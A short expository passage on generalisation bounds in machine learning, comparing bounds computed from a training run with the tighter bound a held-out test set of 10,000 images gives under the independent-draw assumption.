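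All of these bounds also assume that training examples and new data are drawn independently from the same source. Under that assumption, a held-out test set gives a much tighter bound than any of them. With 10,000 held-out test images, the true error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, whatever the shape of the loss. A bound computed from the training run is therefore most useful when there is too little data to set any aside, or when the aim is to explain why the model generalises.
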